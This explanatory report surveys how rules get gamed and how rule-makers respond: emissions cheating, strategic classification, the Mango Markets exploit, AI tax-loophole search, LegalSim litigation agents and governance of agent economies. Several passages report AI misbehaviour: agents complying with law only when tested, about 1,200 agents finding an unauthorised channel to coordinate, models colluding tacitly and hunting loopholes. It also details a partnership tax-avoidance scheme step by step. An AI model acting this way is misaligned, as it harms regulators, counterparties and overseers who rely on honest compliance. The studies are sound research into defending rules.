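Almost no real journey resembles a laboratory schedule. If f is 1%, the car passes the test and averages 476 on the road. If the test looks like ordinary driving and f is 90%, the average falls to 120, and cheating saves the manufacturer very little. UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* quotes Kirill Levchenko, one of Contag's co-authors, as saying that testing on rollers "is just not enough anymore".

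The road test still has boundaries. For instance, it excludes temperatures below −7 °C and above 35 °C, so a car could pollute more at those temperatures without failing. But manufacturers know exactly what limit they have to meet, and they can't tell when someone is checking. That seems a better combination than Canadian taxpayers get.

### The best threshold when people respond to it

Volkswagen could fake a laboratory result for the price of some software. The cost of faking is central to a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo and colleagues, *Strategic Classification*, which treats a published test as a game with two moves. The designer first announces a rule f for accepting people. Each person, who starts with features x, then changes them to whatever y maximises

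f(y) − c(x, y)

where f(y) is the value of the resulting decision and c(x, y) is the cost of the change. The designer wants the final decisions to match what people deserved on their original features.

In a simple example, a bank judges 100 loan applicants by a single score, and their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Only those who start at 60 or above will repay. A loan is worth $1,000 to an applicant and each extra point costs $100 to fake, so applicants will fake up to ten points to get one. If the bank publishes a threshold of 60, everyone who starts at 50 or above gets a loan, and the ten who start below 60 won't repay.

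The bank's best response is a threshold of 70. Applicants who start between 60 and 70 buy the points they need, while anyone below 60 would have to spend more on points than the loan is worth. Every decision is now correct, but ten applicants who were already good have spent an average of $500 each to reach the threshold. The next table shows what happens as software makes faking cheaper.

| Cost of one point | Points worth buying | Threshold that excludes bad applicants | Total spent by good applicants |
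|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 | 70 | $5,000 |
| $50 | 20 | 80 | $10,000 |
| $25 | 40 | 100 | $20,000 |
| $20 | 50 | 110 (impossible) | – |

When faking gets cheaper, good applicants spend more in total, because the threshold has to rise and more of them have to fake to reach it. If faking costs less than $25 a point, no threshold on a 100-point scale works.

The bank also has to know the cost, and the cost has to be similar for everyone, because no single threshold is right for groups with different costs. If half the applicants use software to gain points for $50 each and the rest pay $100, a threshold of 70 admits software users who started at 50. A threshold of 80 keeps them out but also rejects good applicants without software who started between 60 and 70.

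Hardt and colleagues proved that with many features the calculation is computationally intractable in general, but they found an efficient method for a broad class of cost functions. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier once people could game the classifiers. In the model, though, every change counts as gaming. If applicants raise their scores by paying off debts, the bank may be glad that it published the threshold. A rule-maker can do more by measuring something that is hard to fake than by moving the threshold. The European road test is a good example, because making a car that pollutes less is usually the easiest way to get low readings on an ordinary drive.

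### Companies that learn where the line is

Some governments are experimenting with "Rules as Code", which means publishing laws in a form that software can read and check. This should prevent honest mistakes, but it may also help companies find the exact edge of what is legal. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates the second effect. In each run, 80 companies chose repeatedly among seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. They learned which strategies were profitable through Q-learning, the method used in Calvano's pricing experiment, and could also copy profitable competitors.

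The main measure is the share of companies whose actual conduct falls just inside the legal limit. The table gives averages from the last part of 30 runs. Harm is on the model's own scale.

| Rules | Share just inside the limit | Harm to consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous and fixed | 0.367 | 0.175 |
| Machine-readable and fixed | 0.411 | 0.202 |
| Machine-readable, updated in response to harm or clustering | 0.409 | 0.194 |
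| Updated, with random audits and checks on outcomes | 0.380 | 0.177 |

Machine-readable rules increased clustering at the limit, and updating them hardly reduced it because companies moved to the new limit. A regulator that itself used Q-learning did better, at 0.382, but changed its rules far more often. The last design kept the expected number of audits the same but randomised where they fell. It also triggered a review when there were signs of actual harm, even if the company had stayed within the limit.

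Most of the benefit came from the outcome checks. In a smaller set of runs, removing them raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random element raised it only to 0.179. With both removed and a third more audits, harm was 0.196.

The model's parameters are invented rather than estimated from a real industry, so its numbers can't predict what would happen in one. The central result also depends on how the model represents machine-readable rules. When these rules only made the enforcement signal more precise, clustering was 0.376. Most of the rise in clustering came from further assumptions, for example that companies adjust faster and copy each other more under such rules. These assumptions are plausible, but making them comes close to assuming the result. The finding about outcome checks is more useful, though it also depends on an assumption, that regulators can observe harm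 reasonably well.

The paper recommends keeping the law public and randomising who gets inspected. European regulators did roughly this when they kept the NOx limit and varied the drive used to test cars.

### When the program is the only rulebook

On some blockchain exchanges, the rules are a program that carries out whatever it permits. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from one of these, Mango Markets.

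1. Using two accounts, he sold himself more than 480 million futures contracts on MNGO, the exchange's own token, at about four cents each. Whatever one account lost, the other would gain.
2. He bought MNGO on the exchanges from which Mango's program took its prices, and the price rose more than tenfold in under an hour.
3. The program valued the winning account at the new price. Every ten-cent rise added about $48 million of profit on paper.
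4. The program accepted that profit as security for loans. Eisenberg borrowed other cryptocurrencies against it and withdrew them. MNGO then collapsed, leaving the exchange with worthless security.

Eisenberg returned about $67 million after negotiating with holders of the token. He publicly described what he did as "legal open market actions, using the protocol as designed", but in April 2024 a jury in New York convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

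In May 2025 the trial judge overturned all three verdicts against Eisenberg in the Mango case. He vacated the two commodities convictions because New York was the wrong place to try them, which does not by itself prevent a new trial elsewhere. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he found too little evidence of a false statement to an exchange that was open to anyone and ran automatically.

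The ruling doesn't establish that whatever a program permits is legal. The ban on manipulating commodity prices applies even if an exchange's software allows it, and the judge did not find that Eisenberg had complied with the ban. But wire fraud requires deception, and users have few ways to deceive an exchange that requires no promises from them. Written terms, such as a ban on borrowing against a price the borrower has manipulated, would have given prosecutors a stronger basis for the fraud charge.

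Terms help only if someone can find the person who broke them. Eisenberg had named himself, but the operator of an anonymous bot wouldn't. An exchange also needs limits in its program. Mango could have valued tokens at their average price over several hours, or capped loans against a token that so few people traded. Neither limit would have required anyone to judge a trader's intent, which was also the difficulty with spoofing.

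### AI that looks for loopholes in the law

In a 2021 essay, the security researcher Bruce Schneier imagined giving an AI all the world's laws and financial information and the goal of "maximum profit legally". *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) quotes his guess that it would find many new loopholes, including some that people couldn't understand and so would never notice.

Eurisko could fight thousands of battles in simulation, but nobody can test thousands of tax schemes in court. A language model partly removes this obstacle, because it can both propose a scheme and estimate how a judge would see it. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme asked leading models to check known American tax strategies, fill in missing steps and devise complete strategies from scratch. One result was a strategy that the researchers considered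 entirely new. This shows that models can find new strategies, though not how often, and models have improved a great deal since. Researchers have also used AI agents in a simulated legal system called LegalSim to look for exploits of court procedure.

An anti-avoidance standard would apply to a scheme like this even if no lawmaker had imagined it. But it doesn't protect against the unnoticed loopholes Schneier describes, because a tax authority has to find a scheme before a court can judge its purpose. Disclosure duties therefore matter more as schemes become stranger.

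AI could also make standards cheaper to use. In the earlier example, if software cut the cost of predicting and applying the standard from $100 to $15 per use, the rule would become cheaper than the standard only after 180,000 uses instead of 10,000. But Kolt cites several studies that found language models unreliable or unstable as interpreters of law, so the saving isn't available yet for anything important. Better prediction would also help agents exploit standards, because an agent that knew how courts rule could plan schemes that barely comply, much as the simulated companies did with a precise limit.

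### Agents that follow a law's purpose

The alternative is to build agents that don't search for the limits of what the rules allow. Kolt contrasts two views of why people obey the law. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes recommended looking at law as a "bad man" would, someone who cares only about the consequences of being caught. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought a working legal system also needs people who accept its rules as a guide to their own conduct.

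Threats may not work well on an AI agent. Its developer may be reluctant to build in penalties that cost money, and nobody knows whether the prospect of being shut down or losing assets would deter it. An agent that accepted the law in Hart's sense would comply without supervision, and might also respect what a law is for. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues make the related proposal that agents be designed to obey human laws.

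Kolt calls this "a tall order". Developers already struggle to make agents follow instructions reliably, and an agent can learn to respect the law only when it is being tested, much as Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits only during tests. It is also unclear what an agent should do when people disagree about a law's purpose. In Deans Knight, the Tax Court and one Supreme Court justice thought the scheme was consistent with the law's purpose. Perhaps an agent could proceed in such cases only after disclosing its plan to the tax authority, which would leave the judgement to people.

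Companies may not want a purpose-following agent anyway. If it pays $10 million in tax that a competitor's agent avoids, the competitor has $10 million more to spend. A general anti-avoidance rule narrows that gap by making the competitor's saving less certain. But with the penalty from the earlier example and a government that wins half its cases, the competitor still comes out $3.75 million ahead on average.

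## Can a rule be attacked by AI in simulation before it takes effect?

If some companies will use agents that search for loopholes, a rule-maker could run the same search first. The *Traveller* organisers learned what their rules allowed only at the tournament, but in principle they could have run Eurisko's simulated battles themselves. The method has four steps:

1. Write the rule as a program that takes participants' actions and works out what each of them gains or owes.
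2. Give software agents the incentives of the people the rule will bind.
3. Let the agents search for the actions that pay best.
4. Look at what they found, repair the rule if something defeats its purpose, and start again.

Researchers have tried versions of this on partnership tax, income tax and court procedure.

### Breeding tax schemes and audits

*Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) describes STEALTH, a system built at MIT and the non-profit MITRE Corporation to anticipate tax schemes, because banning one scheme tends to produce another. For example, after American auditors learned to detect a shelter called BOSS, promoters came up with "Son of BOSS".

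Researchers tested STEALTH on a known scheme called iBOB, which exploits the tax rules for partnerships. The owners of a partnership, rather than the partnership itself, pay income tax on its gains. The gain on an asset is its sale price minus its "basis", which is usually what the owner paid for it.

1. Mr Jones owns 99% of two partnerships, JonesCo and FamilyTrust. JonesCo owns 99% of a third, NewCo, which owns a hotel worth $200. If NewCo simply sold the hotel, Jones's share of the price would be $198 and his share of the basis $119, so he would have a taxable gain of $79.
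2. Instead, FamilyTrust buys JonesCo's stake in NewCo with a promissory note for $198. Such a note creates a tax bill only when someone pays it, and FamilyTrust never intends to.
3. An election under section 754 of the American tax code lets FamilyTrust reset its share of the hotel's basis to $198.
4. NewCo sells the hotel for $200. Jones's share of the price now equals his share of the basis, so he has no taxable gain.

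STEALTH looks for schemes like this with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the candidates that do best, combines them and makes random changes. Each candidate is a list of transactions. A second population, of audit score sheets, evolves at the same time. A sheet divides one point among several kinds of suspicious event, and the points for the events in a scheme add up to s, which stands for its chance of an audit. If a scheme hides an amount L from tax, its score is

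L × (1 − s)

and the score sheets evolve to make this as small as possible. A scheme that hides $79 scores 79 against a sheet that ignores it, but about 32 against one that gives it 0.6 points.

The search found iBOB in 34 of 100 runs when no score sheet could detect it, but the scheme didn't spread when the sheets could. In a third experiment, each sheet had to leave one kind of event unmonitored, to represent limited staff. Schemes then kept shifting to whatever was unmonitored, and the audits followed more slowly. This pattern resembles real tax enforcement, but Hemberg and colleagues designed the experiment to produce it.

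The researchers also added two more layers of partnerships between NewCo and the hotel. The search found a variant of iBOB that sold the stake directly above the hotel. It never settled on a similar sale higher up the chain, which brings no tax benefit. This is a mildly encouraging sign that the search could adapt a scheme to a new structure, though the researchers had already predicted both possibilities.

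### Taxpayers and a tax-setter that learn together

STEALTH changes the audits but not the tax law. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) let software set the tax rates. Their simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money, and some earn more per house than others. Each simulation lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, a software "planner" chooses a rate for each of seven income brackets, and the revenue is shared equally.

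The workers and the planner learn by reinforcement learning. A worker's reward rises with money and falls with labour. In one version, the planner's reward is equality multiplied by productivity, where equality is highest when everyone has the same amount of money and productivity is total income. Training both sides at once is unstable, because a worker that faces very high random taxes early may learn to do nothing. The researchers therefore trained the workers first and introduced taxes gradually.

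The main comparison was with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which gives the best tax rate at a given income as

(1 − G) / (1 − G + αe)

Here G is the weight society gives to people above that income, α describes how incomes are distributed around it, and e, the elasticity, measures how strongly incomes respond to tax. In a one-step economy that met the formula's assumptions, the planner's tax rates were almost the same as the formula's. In the trading economy, the planner's rates scored higher than the formula's on equality times productivity, by 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten.

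One reason is that the formula treats each person's response separately. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder also lowered the incomes of the poorest workers, because the builder bought less wood and stone from them. A standard estimate of the elasticity e from the simulated data was 0.87, but the formula worked best with e at about 3. With G = 0.2 and α = 1.5 (invented values), the recommended rate is 38% when e is 0.87 and 15% when e is 3.

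An earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), put the gain over the formula at 16%. Compared with no taxes, the planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%.

The workers also learned to time their income. Suppose the first 100 coins a year are taxed at 50% and anything above that at 10%. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax. One who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 50 + 10 = 60. Nobody programmed this trick. It appeared under both the planner's rates and the Saez formula, which taxed some high incomes more lightly than lower ones. It didn't appear under a version of the American federal schedule, whose rates only rise with income. The planner lost revenue to the trick but still collected the most overall.

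The 2020 paper also tested tax schedules on paid human players in groups of four, which few simulation studies do. One of the planner's schedules did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, so the 16% advantage seen in simulation disappeared. It did better than the alternatives on a measure that gives more weight to poorer players. People also blocked one another from reaching resources and trapped rivals in corners, which the software workers had never learned to do. They may have done this partly because the researchers, unable to make trading easy enough to use, had removed it from the human version.

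### Litigants that learn to wear each other down

Court procedure should suit this method because so much of it is written down. In *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025), a plaintiff and a defendant choose among 13 moves, such as requesting documents, filing a motion or offering to settle. A program applies the procedural rules, and a simulated judge grants motions and imposes sanctions with set probabilities.

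One agent learned by reinforcement learning, with the reward

0.20 × (rise in opponent's burden) − 0.01 × (rise in own cost) − 0.01 × (rise in own burden)

A win for the plaintiff added 5 points and a win for the defendant subtracted 5. Under this formula, an agent gains by imposing one unit of burden on the other side even if it takes on 19 units itself. Imposing 25 units of burden earns a plaintiff as many points as winning the case.

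The agents' tactics included:

- repeated, moderate requests for documents, which ran up the opponent's costs but stayed below the level that draws sanctions
- settlement offers between those requests, which put pressure on the opponent even when the case was weak
- filings that used up the opponent's time.

Lawyers know all of these moves. Badhe also describes filing for bankruptcy to freeze a case for 60 steps, but the language model's instructions gave that move as an example of how to cause delay, so the model can hardly have discovered it.

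The table compares the trained agent with three others. The exploit score combines the costs, delay and settlement pressure an agent imposes, and includes a penalty if the agent is sanctioned.

| Agent | Win rate (settlements count as half) | Rating from games between all agents | Exploit score as plaintiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 74.2% | −97.6 | 1.3 |
| Learns which tactic to use, then asks GPT-4o for a move | 57.1% | 99.6 | 1.1 |
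| GPT-4o alone | 43.3% | 95.9 | 15.8 |
| Fixed, hand-written strategy | 25.4% | −97.9 | 40.0 |

The trained agent ranks first by win rate but almost last by rating. Taken literally, the ratings imply that it would lose almost every game against either agent that uses GPT-4o. An agent with that record couldn't win 74% of its games in a league where every agent played every other agent equally often.

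Badhe suggests that ratings reward an agent for avoiding heavy defeats, but that doesn't explain such a large gap. More likely, the win rates come from a narrower set of games. The rates of the two GPT-4o agents add up to almost exactly 100%, and so do those of the other two, as they would if each agent had mainly played the other in its pair. The trained agent seems to have learned to beat one weak opponent, since it practised only against the hand-written strategy and had an advantage only against that opponent in the pairwise results.

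The highest exploit score, oddly, also belongs to the hand-written strategy, which was not trained and won the least. The paper concludes that stricter sanctions reduce exploitation, but in its own figures the average score rises from 24.6 at the most lenient setting to 25.7 at the strictest. LegalSim's experimental design is useful, but these results are weak evidence about which procedural rules need changing.

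### From the simulator to the real rule

A simulation can turn up loopholes that don't exist in the real law. In LegalSim's tax rules, citing certain sections of the tax code extends a pause in collection by three steps. A real judge would be unlikely to extend the pause just because someone cited a statute. STEALTH's coded tax law lacks the American "economic substance" doctrine, under which a transaction needs a business purpose apart from saving tax. Like Canada's anti-avoidance rule, the doctrine could defeat a scheme that satisfies every coded condition.

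A simulator can also miss real loopholes, because agents can find only the moves it allows. STEALTH's iBOB experiments had five parties and ten things to exchange, which gave 5 × 5 × 10 × 10 = 2,500 possible transactions, many of them impossible in practice. They left out moves open to a real tax adviser, such as setting up a sixth company or a new kind of note.

Testers also have to assume the agents' incentives. An agent that earns points for burdening its opponent will look for ways to do so, but its success is weak evidence of how often real litigants would do the same. The simulation of machine-readable rules by He had a similar weakness. Even with the right incentives, one rule can lead to several stable outcomes. *Deep mechanism design* discusses shared resources such as fish stocks, where self-interested users may either hold back and preserve the stock or take too much and destroy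 it. A tester who runs the simulation once may see only one of these outcomes.

These problems matter more when a search finds no exploit than when it finds one. A lawyer can check a reported exploit against the real law, and ruling out a false alarm takes a few hours. A search that finds nothing shows only that these agents, with these moves and incentives, didn't find a loophole.

Testing a search method on rules with known loopholes helps show how much confidence to place in it when it finds none in a new rule. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) does this with past regulations that institutions have since patched. Language models trained by reinforcement learning rediscovered historical loopholes in a sandbox where other models played the institutions and wrote patches. The paper suggests that regulators could use the same method on proposed legislation, with human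 experts checking each result. However, a model may remember a famous loophole from its training data, which would make rediscovering it easier than finding one in a new bill.

Language models can also work directly from the text of a law, which avoids some of the meaning lost in translating it into code. But they are less reliable than a simulator at determining whether a scheme succeeds. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, the study in which a model invented a new tax strategy, tested three models in 2025, and none consistently produced workable strategies. Current models are probably better, but somebody still has to check their schemes.

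### Releasing a technology that nobody uses

Participants can also exploit the practice of repairing a rule in response to new threats. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) shows that a party can release a technology that neither side ends up using and still gain, because the regulator changes the market in response.

They used data from about 80,000 games between 13 language models. In the bargaining games, two models take turns proposing how to split a sum that shrinks with each round of delay. Alice and Bob each choose a model to bargain for them. The regulator chooses among eight versions of the market, which differ in whether the parties know each other's cost of waiting, whether they can exchange messages and how long they can bargain. It picks the version with the fairest expected result. If Alice gets a share p, fairness is

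1 − 4(p − 0.5)²

so an equal split scores 1 and a 60–40 split scores 0.96.

In the paper's main example, four models are available at first, and the regulator chooses a market in which neither party knows the other's cost of waiting. Alice then releases a fifth model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The regulator calculates that fairness would fall if it kept this market, and switches to one in which each party knows the other's cost.

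| | Before the release | After it, in the old market | After it, in the new market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's model | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Bob's model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Alice's payoff | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Bob's payoff | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Fairness | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.990 |

Alice gains 0.03 and Bob loses 0.04, even though nobody uses the new model. Only a third of Alice's gain comes from the regulator's response. If the regulator had kept the old market, Alice would have used Gemini and still gained 0.02, and Bob would have lost 0.10. So the regulator was right to switch in this case, and a promise never to redesign the market wouldn't have deterred Alice.

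The first version of the paper covers more than 50,000 simulated cases in which one more model becomes available. In about a third of the cases where one party gained and the other lost, neither party used the new model. When the regulator left the market unchanged, the regulator's own measure of success got worse in roughly 40% of cases.

A revised version also lets the regulator ban some models. Allowing a few bans makes the effect more common. With seven models and up to four bans, the regulator has 99 lists of bans and eight markets to choose from, or 792 combinations, so its best choice can be very different after a release. Allowing enough bans makes the effect rarer, because the regulator can ban the new model along with others.

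Shapira and colleagues calculated these results from games between models and didn't observe any real regulator. Their simulated regulator has access to the outcome of every option and redesigns a whole market to raise fairness from 0.976 to 0.990. A real one would probably wait for clearer evidence and consider the cost of switching, which would make it harder for Alice to predict. Still, a simulation with a fixed list of tools would miss this kind of exploit. To catch it, a rule-maker has to let the simulated participants introduce new tools and also simulate its own procedure for revising the rule.

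### Has anyone used this on a real rule?

None of these studies reports that a regulator, exchange or legislature has tested a draft rule this way. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind STEALTH, lists MITRE grants for the project from September 2012 to August 2015 but doesn't mention any use by a tax authority. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their results were "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". The Bank of England's simulations of AI trading are related, but they are about herding rather than loopholes in a proposed rule.

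People have also searched rules for loopholes by hand. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) works through strategies that companies might use to get around the European Union's AI Act, and cites a similar exercise on SB 1047, a California AI bill. Human analysts can consider moves that a simulator doesn't include, but they can't try thousands of combinations.

Rules that are already programs, such as an exchange's order matching or a contest's scoring, are the easiest to test by simulation because no one has to translate them into code and risk changing what they mean. Mango Markets, for example, could have run a copy of its lending program against simulated traders who were free to push up the price of its token.

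## What rules are proposed for institutions whose members are AI agents?

So far, AI agents have mostly appeared as new participants in institutions built for people. Some researchers instead study institutions whose members are mostly agents that trade, review or negotiate with one another. Agents can organise themselves without being asked to. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation, but according to Törnberg, they found an unauthorised way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work.

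### Members that can be copied

Human institutions rely on each member having one body and one history. A trader who cheats keeps a reputation for cheating, and a suspended doctor can't have a copy practice instead.

Copying weakens reputation because an owner can restart an agent with a bad record under a new name, much as a bug reporter with a bad score can open a new account. A good record is also less reliable, because the owner can run a cheaper model under a trusted name.

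Sanctions weaken for the same reason. An owner can abandon a fined identity and get a new one, so a fine never costs more than the replacement. If a new identity costs $10, a $1,000 fine costs the owner at most $10. A deposit, like those proposed for bug reports, would raise the cost of replacement.

Agents that share a model judge less independently. Suppose each reviewer misses a certain kind of flaw 10% of the time. Three independent reviewers all miss it 0.1% of the time, but three copies with the same blind spot all miss it 10% of the time. Hadfield and Koh warn in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that copying an agent within and between companies could produce mistakes that don't cancel out.

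Each proposal tries to restore something that institutions used to be able to assume.

| Old assumption | Proposed way to restore it |
|---|---|
| Somebody answers for what each member does | Registration and liability |
| People have time to stop a failure from spreading | Agent markets partly separated from the human economy |
| Members contribute as well as take, and judge independently | Review credits and mixed panels of reviewers |
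| Breaking a rule costs more than it brings in | A published ladder of penalties |
| The rule-maker knows roughly what members can do and want | Rewards that lead agents to reveal it |

### Identity and liability

Societies had to invent legal identity for people. Hadfield and Koh recall that the Qin rulers of ancient China imposed surnames to help collect taxes, and that in Athens only registered citizens could own land or enforce contracts in court. Companies now register so that they can sue and be sued. AI agents have no comparable system, and Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to build one.

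One proposed rule would register each agent that makes contracts to a person or company that is liable for everything the agent does. It would then matter less that agents can be copied, because the owner could still be held liable after an agent is gone. But the law rarely holds people liable for what they could not foresee or prevent. Someone who acts through a human agent is usually liable only for what that agent had, or seemed to have, authority to do. An instruction such as "go make $1 million" leaves that authority very unclear. If courts excused owners for actions they did not foresee, owners would have a reason to give vague instructions and avoid watching too closely. Firms have a similar incentive under a spoofing law that requires intent.

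One proposal is to make an AI agent a legal person, as a company is. This works only if the agent holds assets that a court can seize. If an agent with $1,000 causes $1 million of damage, its victims can recover only $1,000, so owners would have a reason to limit their agents' assets. Compulsory insurance might fix that, but it would add the cost of premiums.

Neither approach settles who is responsible when many agents cause harm together, a question that *Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* lists as an open problem. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating a coordinated group of agents as one accountable entity, like a corporation. A court would then have to decide which agents belonged to the group, rather than which one was at fault.

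Rule-makers must also decide how long an agent's record should last. Hadfield and Koh cite theoretical work in which erasing old records helps, for example by keeping customers from concentrating on the few agents with long, favourable histories. But in one model, cooperation among long-lived participants always breaks down if agents can erase or falsify their own records. A time limit is therefore safe only if the rule-maker controls deletion.

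Tomašev and colleagues propose giving agents permanent identifiers and signed credentials. For example, a marketplace could certify that an agent had completed a sale, and later buyers could check the signature. Where a scheme gives something to each person, the agents' owners would have to prove that they are unique human beings, perhaps with an iris scan or by having other people vouch for them. That would make false-name bidding harder, though people could still sell the use of their identities.

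Registration costs small users the most per agent. Suppose registering an operator costs $500. A company with 10,000 agents pays five cents for each, while a hobbyist with one agent pays the full $500. A rule-maker could exempt small transactions, and Tomašev and colleagues describe disposable identifiers, which need no registration, for temporary agents. But an operator with 1,000 disposable agents could avoid registering by splitting one large transaction into 1,000 small ones.

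### Markets kept partly separate

Liability mostly helps after something has gone wrong. Tomašev and colleagues also want to limit how far the damage spreads. They call a market where agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy". Its permeability is how much events inside and outside it can affect each other. They expect the agent economy to arise by accident and be highly permeable unless people design it otherwise. A crash like the 2010 flash crash could then spread directly into ordinary business.

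One possible barrier is a separate currency. Agents would pay one another in credits, which people could exchange for ordinary money only through regulated channels. If those channels convert at most $1 million a day, an agent that steals $1 billion in credits can convert only $1 million of them that day.

A separate currency would also let the rule-maker give every user the same budget, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing time and data. The aim, borrowed from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that no user should prefer another's purchases and leftover credits to their own. Equal budgets don't guarantee this, because a more capable agent may bid better.

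A later paper from the same group, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), proposes stronger barriers. Agents would reach outside data only through vetted connections, and people would check payments, code and messages before they affected anything real. The volume of checks would make this difficult. If agents propose 50,000 outside actions a day and one person can properly check 200, the market needs 250 checkers. *Virtual Agent Economies* accepts that human oversight in real time will often be impossible.

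Complete separation would defeat the purpose, since an agent can't book a hotel room without dealing with a hotel. No single company controls permeability, because owners can move their agents from a market that restricts conversion to one that doesn't. Separation seems most practical where one body controls every exit, such as in a supervised pilot or inside a single company.

### Törnberg's seven principles

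Even a well-isolated market needs members who cooperate and judge well. Törnberg draws seven principles from research on human institutions and illustrates them with scientific publishing, where agents can write papers much faster than anyone can review them reliably.

1. Members who benefit from shared work have to contribute to it.
2. Editors and other authorities earn their position through their record, explain their decisions and face independent appeals.
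3. Different jobs stay separate. Judging whether a finding is sound, for example, is separate from deciding how much attention it deserves.
4. Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and record their views before seeing anyone else's.
5. The institution rewards criticism and replication, and revises what it has published when necessary.
6. People set the goals and the acceptable risks, and agents choose how to pursue them.
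7. The institution tests its own rules and changes them when they have unintended effects.

Most of these rules would suit a human institution equally well. The fourth directly addresses shared blind spots, though models from different companies may still have learned the same mistakes from the same data.

To apply the first principle, Törnberg proposes that operators earn credits for adequate reviews and editorial decisions, and use them to submit papers. Suppose each paper needs three reviews, each review earns one credit and each submission requires three credits (all figures here are invented). An operator that submits 100 papers must then supply 300 reviews, so the number of reviews grows with the number of submissions. If a paper costs $1 to generate and a careful review costs $5 in computing, the three reviews raise the operator's total cost per paper from $1 to $16.

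Törnberg warns that operators may respond with superficial reviews. Suppose a superficial review costs five cents, and the journal checks one review in ten and withholds the credit if it is bad. The operator still earns nine credits from every ten superficial reviews, so each credit costs about six cents, and the cost of submitting a paper falls from $16 to about $1.17. To remove the profit, the journal would have to deduct nine more credits for each failed check, because a superficial review earns 0.9 credits on average and the expected deduction would be 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. The checks also need reviewers, which raises the number of credits required per submission to about 3.3.

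Collusion is another risk. An operator with four accounts could submit a paper from one and review it from the other three, earning back the three credits it spent. Assigning reviewers at random makes this much harder. An operator that secretly controls 5% of a large reviewer pool would supply all three reviewers for about one paper in 8,000.

Operators could also farm credits by reviewing only easy papers. Törnberg proposes charging more for submissions that need more evaluation. Rewarding reviewers on the same basis would help, but someone would have to estimate how much evaluation each paper needs. Newcomers also face a barrier because they must review before they can publish.

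Penalties in credits have the same weakness as fines, because an operator can abandon an account that is nine credits in debt. Törnberg therefore wants identifiable people or organisations, not their agents, to be accountable. The scheme depends on the registration that Hadfield and Koh discuss.

### The governance graph

People follow rules partly out of moral commitment, emotion and concern for their reputation. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) assume that agents may have no reliable equivalent of these motives, so their design relies entirely on published penalties. They arrange the penalties in a "governance graph", a set of possible standings for an agent and the permitted moves between them. One version has four standings: active, warned, fined and suspended.

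1. A public file lists the standings, the conditions that trigger each move, and the penalties.
2. A monitoring program compares agents' visible actions with those conditions. It might look for signs that two sellers have divided a market.
3. If a condition is met, an enforcement program checks that the file allows the move, changes the agent's standing, applies the penalty and logs what it did.
4. An agent returns to active standing when a penalty expires or when it has behaved well for long enough.

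Each move can also have a cooldown, a minimum time before it can happen to the same agent again. A graph with only two standings, active and suspended, would impose the same penalty on a minor pricing oddity as on systematic manipulation. It also matters that agents can recover their standing, since an agent that never can has little to lose by breaking the rules. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* lists punishment cascades and failures of repair among the expected problems in groups of agents.

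Pierucci and colleagues argue that checking a graph is easier than checking the agents. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs that might misbehave together, whereas the graph needs checking only once. But this comparison understates the work of checking the graph, which includes confirming that penalties exceed the gains from misbehaviour, and those gains depend on what agents can do together.

### Fines against a written ban

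A companion paper tested the graph on tacit collusion. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, as the companion is also called, give the condition for deterrence as

pS ≥ Δπ

where Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, p is the chance that it leads to a penalty and S is the size of the penalty. If collusion brings in $200 and leads to a penalty a quarter of the time, the penalty has to be at least $800.

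They used the kind of market in which an earlier study had found language models specialising in different products. Two firms chose how much of two products to make, and prices fell as total output rose. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, which gave six pairings. Each pairing played 15 times under each of three sets of rules, for 90 runs per set:

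- no rules against collusion
- a written notice in the instructions that prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that decisions might be monitored
- a governance graph, with fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit (at least $200), temporary suspension for persistent coordination, and a notice each round showing each firm's standing and how to improve it.

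The researchers graded collusion from 0 to 4 according to how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded the levels expected from competing firms.

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (grade 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with grade 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

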